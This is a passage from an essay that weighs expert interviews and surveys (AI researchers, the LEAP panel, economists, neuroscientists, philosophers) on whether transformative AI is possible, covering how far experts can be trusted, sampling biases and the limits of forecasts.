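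The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked 17 scientists who had come to give seminars the question in the title of Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023), *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?* The article groups their answers by type. Only one, from Teresa Guillamón Vivancos of the Instituto de Neurociencias in Alicante, appears under a plain "No". She doubted that people could reproduce abilities they do not understand. At the other extreme, Dmitriy Aronov of Columbia University thought AI could completely replicate everything a human does.

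The answers are hard to compare, because nobody defined "flexible" and several speakers addressed something else. Michael Platt, for example, talked about how soldiers might come to trust robots. André Fenton of New York University gave one of the more informative replies. He saw no objection in principle but expected a very long wait, because he thought the messy biology of cells affects how people think. He suggested that a machine might not need this biology to drive a car, but that the biology might help someone become a better political leader. An interviewer following the procedure would have asked what the biology contributes to leadership, and then asked someone like Marblestone to respond to the answer.

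### When is an expert's judgement reliable?

A non-specialist who hears two experts disagree usually can't check their reasoning directly. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five things that person can look at instead: how the two experts argue and answer each other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of the two, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

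Track records are of limited use for transformative AI because nobody has yet seen it happen. Published exchanges like the one between Jones and Davidson help more, since a reader can see which points each man answered and which he conceded. But a quick debater can do well while being wrong. Goldman also warned that additional experts who agree add little if they all took their view from the same person. Marblestone's and Sarpeshkar's similar figures would be stronger evidence if each had reached his without knowing the other's.

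In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out the conditions under which both would trust it. The expert must work in an environment with stable patterns and have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced firefighters and chess players meet these conditions, unlike people who forecast politics decades ahead. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

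By that standard, the same expert can be reliable on one point and not on another. Pearlmutter's estimate that learning doubles the computing required comes from algorithms that engineers have run and optimised many times, and he called it "a number we actually understand". His view of how much a biological synapse computes has not been repeatedly tested and corrected in the same way. Jones knows a lot about how past automation affected prices and output, but no economist has practice predicting industrial revolutions. An investigator should therefore give most weight to what experts say about the parts they work with, and much less to their overall judgement of transformative AI.

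### Biases and what to do about them

People who agree to talk about advanced AI may differ from those who don't. Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, which avoided attracting only people who cared about it, but very few people responded, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Carlsmith found some of his experts through other experts and people he knew, which he thought had probably favoured those who believe the brain needs less computing. Inviting people at random helps, as does reporting how many declined. An investigator looking for the strongest obstacle should also seek out known critics, such as Landgrebe and Smith on computability or Dettmers on hardware, even though this makes the sample less representative.

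Experts may also defer to the interviewer. Before asking whether general AI would ever arrive, Gates described the recent successes of deep learning and the money, talent and competition behind it, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Mentioning a number, such as 100 operations per spike, can similarly encourage experts to agree with it. It is better to ask for the expert's own figure first and to interview people separately. The interviewer can be too deferential to the expert, too. If an expert gives a conclusion without a reason that the interviewer could explain to a critic, the interviewer still needs to ask for one.

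Financial interests are a problem on both sides of these conversations. Marblestone and Christiano worked for AI companies, and Carlsmith also names both as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which was paying for his research. Amodei, one of Karnofsky's three advisers, now runs Anthropic and would have far more to gain or lose from the same conversation today. Professional interests can also bias experts in either direction. Kording remarked that people in his field often take a position without much evidence "if it makes their research more important". Those who think of the brain as a deep learning system tend to regard neurons as simple, while some experimentalists regard them as extremely complicated. The investigator should publish these interests, include people with opposing ones, prefer arguments that someone with no stake can check, and give extra weight to admissions that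 go against the speaker's interest.

Finally, experts often answer questions outside their own field. Guillamón Vivancos is a neuroscientist, but her claim that people cannot build what they do not understand is about engineering, and engineers already build neural networks whose workings they can't fully explain. Christiano, a computer scientist, based his energy limit partly on what he expected physicists and chemists to think. Such remarks can still be right, and outsiders sometimes notice what specialists overlook. It helps to mark these remarks in the notes and check them with someone who works on the subject. In Christiano's case, a biochemist could say whether ten molecules of ATP is a reasonable minimum.

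## What do surveys of experts say, field by field?

Conversations bring out arguments, but surveys with fixed questions can measure how common a view is, at least among the people who answer. If one neuroscientist thinks that single cells do a great deal of computing, for example, a survey can help a non-specialist judge whether a tenth of the field agrees or most of it. Each survey covers only part of the claim that transformative AI is possible, and which part depends on the exact wording of the questions.

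### AI researchers: tasks and occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied in October 2023. In one question, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In another, they asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which they defined in almost the same words. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, so they cover the capability and cost claims together but not the impact claim.

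| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks. This gap is hard to justify. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, or nearly every job.

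Grace and colleagues do not know why people expected full automation later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, people asked about occupations had already estimated when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher, and had then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon's work may make full automation seem more remote than thinking about "tasks" in general. Second, only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

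The format of the answer affected the forecasts too. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. On the question about tasks, the average forecast reached 50% in 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. Answers that change this much with the wording are a poor guide to when such AI will arrive, but a somewhat better guide to whether it is possible, because the average forecast eventually reached 50% however the question was asked.

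Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, so the published dates do not show how many respondents gave them. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 had a separate box for "never". Of their 170 respondents, 28 (16.5%) said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 90%, seven (4%) that it would never reach 50%, and two (1%) that it would never reach 10%. Only the last two respondents came close to calling such machines impossible. Someone whose confidence never reaches 90% may expect a war or a ban to prevent them. A much larger share of Gates's interviewees, 30 of 97, said at some point that machines would never replace people in all current jobs, which may be another sign that jobs sound harder to automate than tasks.

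AI researchers also expected large effects. The median respondent to a 2023 survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. This supports the claim about impact, but the respondents were experts in AI rather than economics.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

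Most surveys question people once, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports its first results. The panel, known as LEAP, includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so an average of their answers does not represent any single field.

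Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026, including two questions that come close to asking about transformative AI. One concerned AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
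- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for the date was 2050. The question covers the capability claim for desk work and a loose version of the cost claim. A system that cost five times a worker's wage would not replace many workers, but could still meet Karnofsky's science criterion.

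The other question was about where AI would stand in 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10.

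Levels 9 and 10 are roughly what Karnofsky means by transformative, so these experts in effect gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2040. Superforecasters gave it about 32%. Among people who had also answered the previous summer, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Even a carefully designed panel can produce numbers that are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. Someone certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose it would answer 23%, and so would someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would. The same answer could therefore reflect very different beliefs about how likely the rapid scenario was. The Forecasting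 Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected the wording of its report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

### Economists: capable machines, ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the impact claim from the other two. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

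- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

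Respondents chose among scenarios in which a capability counted only if AI could match people's reliability at no greater cost. They then forecast the American economy twice, first based on their overall expectations and then assuming a given scenario had come true. The second kind of forecast tests the claim about AI's impact, because it takes AI's capabilities as given.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
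|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The groups largely agree about what AI will be able to do. Economists gave rapid AI progress, whatever its economic effects, an average chance of 14%. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year around 2050. That is below 4%, which is double the ordinary rate and the loosest growth threshold that anyone has used for a transformative effect. The median economist also expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year, below the 3% to 5% that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's definition requires. With rapid progress, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. In the extreme scenario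 from Korinek and colleagues, AI that does only cognitive work raises output by more than that by 2030.

These answers are evidence against the impact claim, at least for the next 25 years, but how strong it is depends on the economists' reasons. In their written explanations, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, adds ageing populations, trade wars, and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it.

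Nearly all of these are reasons for delay or a smaller effect, and none is a law of economics. Respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if that happened.

Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed historical figures prominently beside the questions. The economists were far from certain about growth around 2050 under rapid progress, with median forecasts running from 1% at the tenth percentile to 7% at the ninetieth. They also expected that the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, due to AI.

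This survey is a weak test of opinion about explosive growth because Karger and colleagues treated any growth above 10% as 10% when they combined individual forecasts into one distribution. The medians are unaffected, but the combined figures do not distinguish someone who expects 11% from someone who expects 30%.

### What economists disagree about

Two economists with different growth forecasts might disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. Suppose both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other gives it 20%. The middle half of the economists surveyed gave chances roughly between these two. The two economists' overall forecasts would be 2.37% and 2.5%, a difference of 0.13 percentage points. If they instead agreed on the chance of rapid progress, but one expected growth to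 be 0.5 points higher in every scenario, their forecasts would differ by 0.5 points.

Karger and colleagues did a similar calculation for the whole group. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance, a measure of the pooled forecasts' spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
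|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes about fifty times as much to the spread of growth forecasts for 2030 as disagreement about the pace of AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly agreed about the economics and disagreed about how capable AI would become.

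The table probably understates the importance of pace because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Someone sure of slow progress and someone sure of moderate progress therefore don't count as disagreeing about which scenario will happen. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. But separating the two scenarios would be unlikely to reverse the result, because the median economist expected growth in 2030 to be only 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress than with slow.

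Respondents may also have imagined different machines when reading the same description. Those who departed from the description of rapid progress usually assumed faster gains in thinking and slower gains in robotics. Some apparent disagreement about economics may therefore come from different assumptions about robots.

A more basic limitation is that disagreement about pace affects growth forecasts only as much as people expect pace to affect growth. If everyone expected growth of 2.5% without rapid progress and 30% with it, raising the chance of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would raise the overall forecast by more than three and a half percentage points. The calculation describes a group that mostly expects small effects, and it doesn't show that the group is right.

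The main result has some independent support. LEAP respondents in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than this sample had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Asking economists about adoption and bottlenecks would therefore help more to resolve the dispute over growth than asking them when AGI will arrive.

Most economists were very unsure of their own forecasts, and this uncertainty, rather than disagreement between them, accounts for the largest share of the spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the spread on LEAP's questions came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2025, for example, LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 at 60%. Wladawsky-Berger reports that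 the quarter of experts who thought this least likely gave 30%, and the quarter who thought it most likely gave 81%.

### Neuroscientists: is the structure enough?

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. This is relevant to the capability claim because it affects whether whole brain emulation could work, and to the cost claim because it affects how much biological detail an emulation would have to include.

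About 70% of respondents agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or at what scale, the same question that divided Kording from Pearlmutter and Marblestone. The median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that someone could in theory extract a memory from a static picture of a brain's structure, and a similar chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to build an emulation. The median predicted dates for a successful emulation were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

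The 40% is not the chance that a computer could do what a brain does. A static picture of a brain might leave out something that researchers could record from a living one, such as how quickly each cell responds. Recovering one person's memories is also harder than building a machine that can do science, since the machine would not need any particular person's memories. A neuroscientist could put the chance of emulation from a preserved brain near zero and still think that engineers will build machines as capable as people.

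The neuroscientists' date for a human emulation is also much later than the AI researchers' dates for machines that outperform people at every task. Both could be right, because engineers may find a design that does not copy the brain. But the neuroscientists' answers suggest that anyone relying on emulation to show that transformative AI can be built with realistic resources may have to wait a long time.

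### Philosophers: what follows from physicalism?

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 results of the PhilPapers survey, the best-known survey of professional philosophers. Of the 1,785 respondents, about 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and about 32% rejected or leaned against it.

The 32% figure for opposition to physicalism probably overstates how many philosophers would reject the first premise of the argument from the brain, that a physical system produces human thought and everything people do by thinking. The premise is about what people do, while much of the dispute over physicalism is about what experience is. An opponent of physicalism has to reject the premise only if they also think that something nonphysical changes what people say and do. Chalmers, for example, is sympathetic to dualism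 but expects capable machines, while Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who don't expect them.

In the same survey, about two thirds of those who answered said that Searle's room does not understand Chinese, and about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Neither result counts against the capability claim, because that claim is about the work machines could do.

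### What a date reveals about possibility

Most of these surveys ask when something will happen, not whether it could. We can still learn something about possibility from the forecasts, because anyone who gives an event some chance of happening must, to be consistent, give it at least the same chance of being possible.

The median LEAP expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and so must think it at least 80% likely that AGI is possible. The remaining 20% covers war, regulation, slow research and a panel that refuses to agree, as well as any doubt about possibility. Grace and colleagues' average forecast for all occupations reaches 50% in 2116, which implies only that the chance that such AI is possible is at least 50%.

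These minimums apply only to what the surveys asked about. AGI in LEAP's question excludes physical work, and none of the dates for capable machines implies that they would transform the world. The economists' 14% for rapid progress by 2030 is also no evidence that such AI is impossible.

### Who answers, and when

The average opinion of the people who answer a survey may differ from the average opinion of their field. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 (about 2.5%) remained in the final sample. The survey took eight hours on average, so even at $100 an hour it appealed to people with time and interest. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented regions and levels of experience, the main results changed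 little, but this weighting does not correct for differences in interest.

Grace and colleagues' 15% response rate was ordinary for a large survey of experts. They paid respondents $50, kept the invitation vague and compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to answer. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level machines would arrive, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample.

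Different samples can produce very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, 73% of whom claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, compared with 2047 in Grace and colleagues' survey. A headline that "experts expect AGI by 2030" could therefore depend entirely on who was surveyed, though the comparison doesn't show which group is right.

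Survey answers also go out of date. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, experts forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was a task that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, more than seven months before the end of the year, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

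Forecasters have also predicted dates that were too early. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15. So experts don't consistently predict dates that are too late, but forecasts made before 2026 don't reflect what AI has done since. Respondents to the PhilPapers survey answered even earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. New AI systems are less relevant to the dispute over physicalism than to forecasts about mathematical proofs, though they might change what philosophers think about machine consciousness.

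### Using surveys and conversations together

A survey can show that a quarter of experts hold a view, which a small set of interviews cannot. But experts can give the same survey answer for very different reasons, and a survey would not have recorded why the computational neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed was sceptical.

Written explanations can reveal more of an expert's reasoning than numbers alone, but less than an interview could. Karger and colleagues asked for reasons along with numbers and offered $500 prizes for the best explanations. From the answers, they learned that economists were thinking mostly about slow adoption. But nobody could ask follow-up questions. If an economist forecast 3.5% growth under rapid progress, an interviewer could have asked which tasks would still hold back the economy twenty years after robots could work in any factory. The economist might have named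 a bottleneck that growth models leave out, or raised the forecast.

Surveys and interviews therefore work best in sequence. A survey can show where experts disagree and who holds the extreme positions. Researchers can then interview people at both ends, such as a neuroscientist who puts the chance that a memory can be read from a brain's structure at 5% and one who puts it at 95%. If the interviews trace the disagreement to a specific question, such as whether a synapse's strength is visible in its shape, researchers can include that question in the next survey. They could also ask experts in every field whether they know of any work that no machine could ever do, and require a reason from anyone who answers yes.
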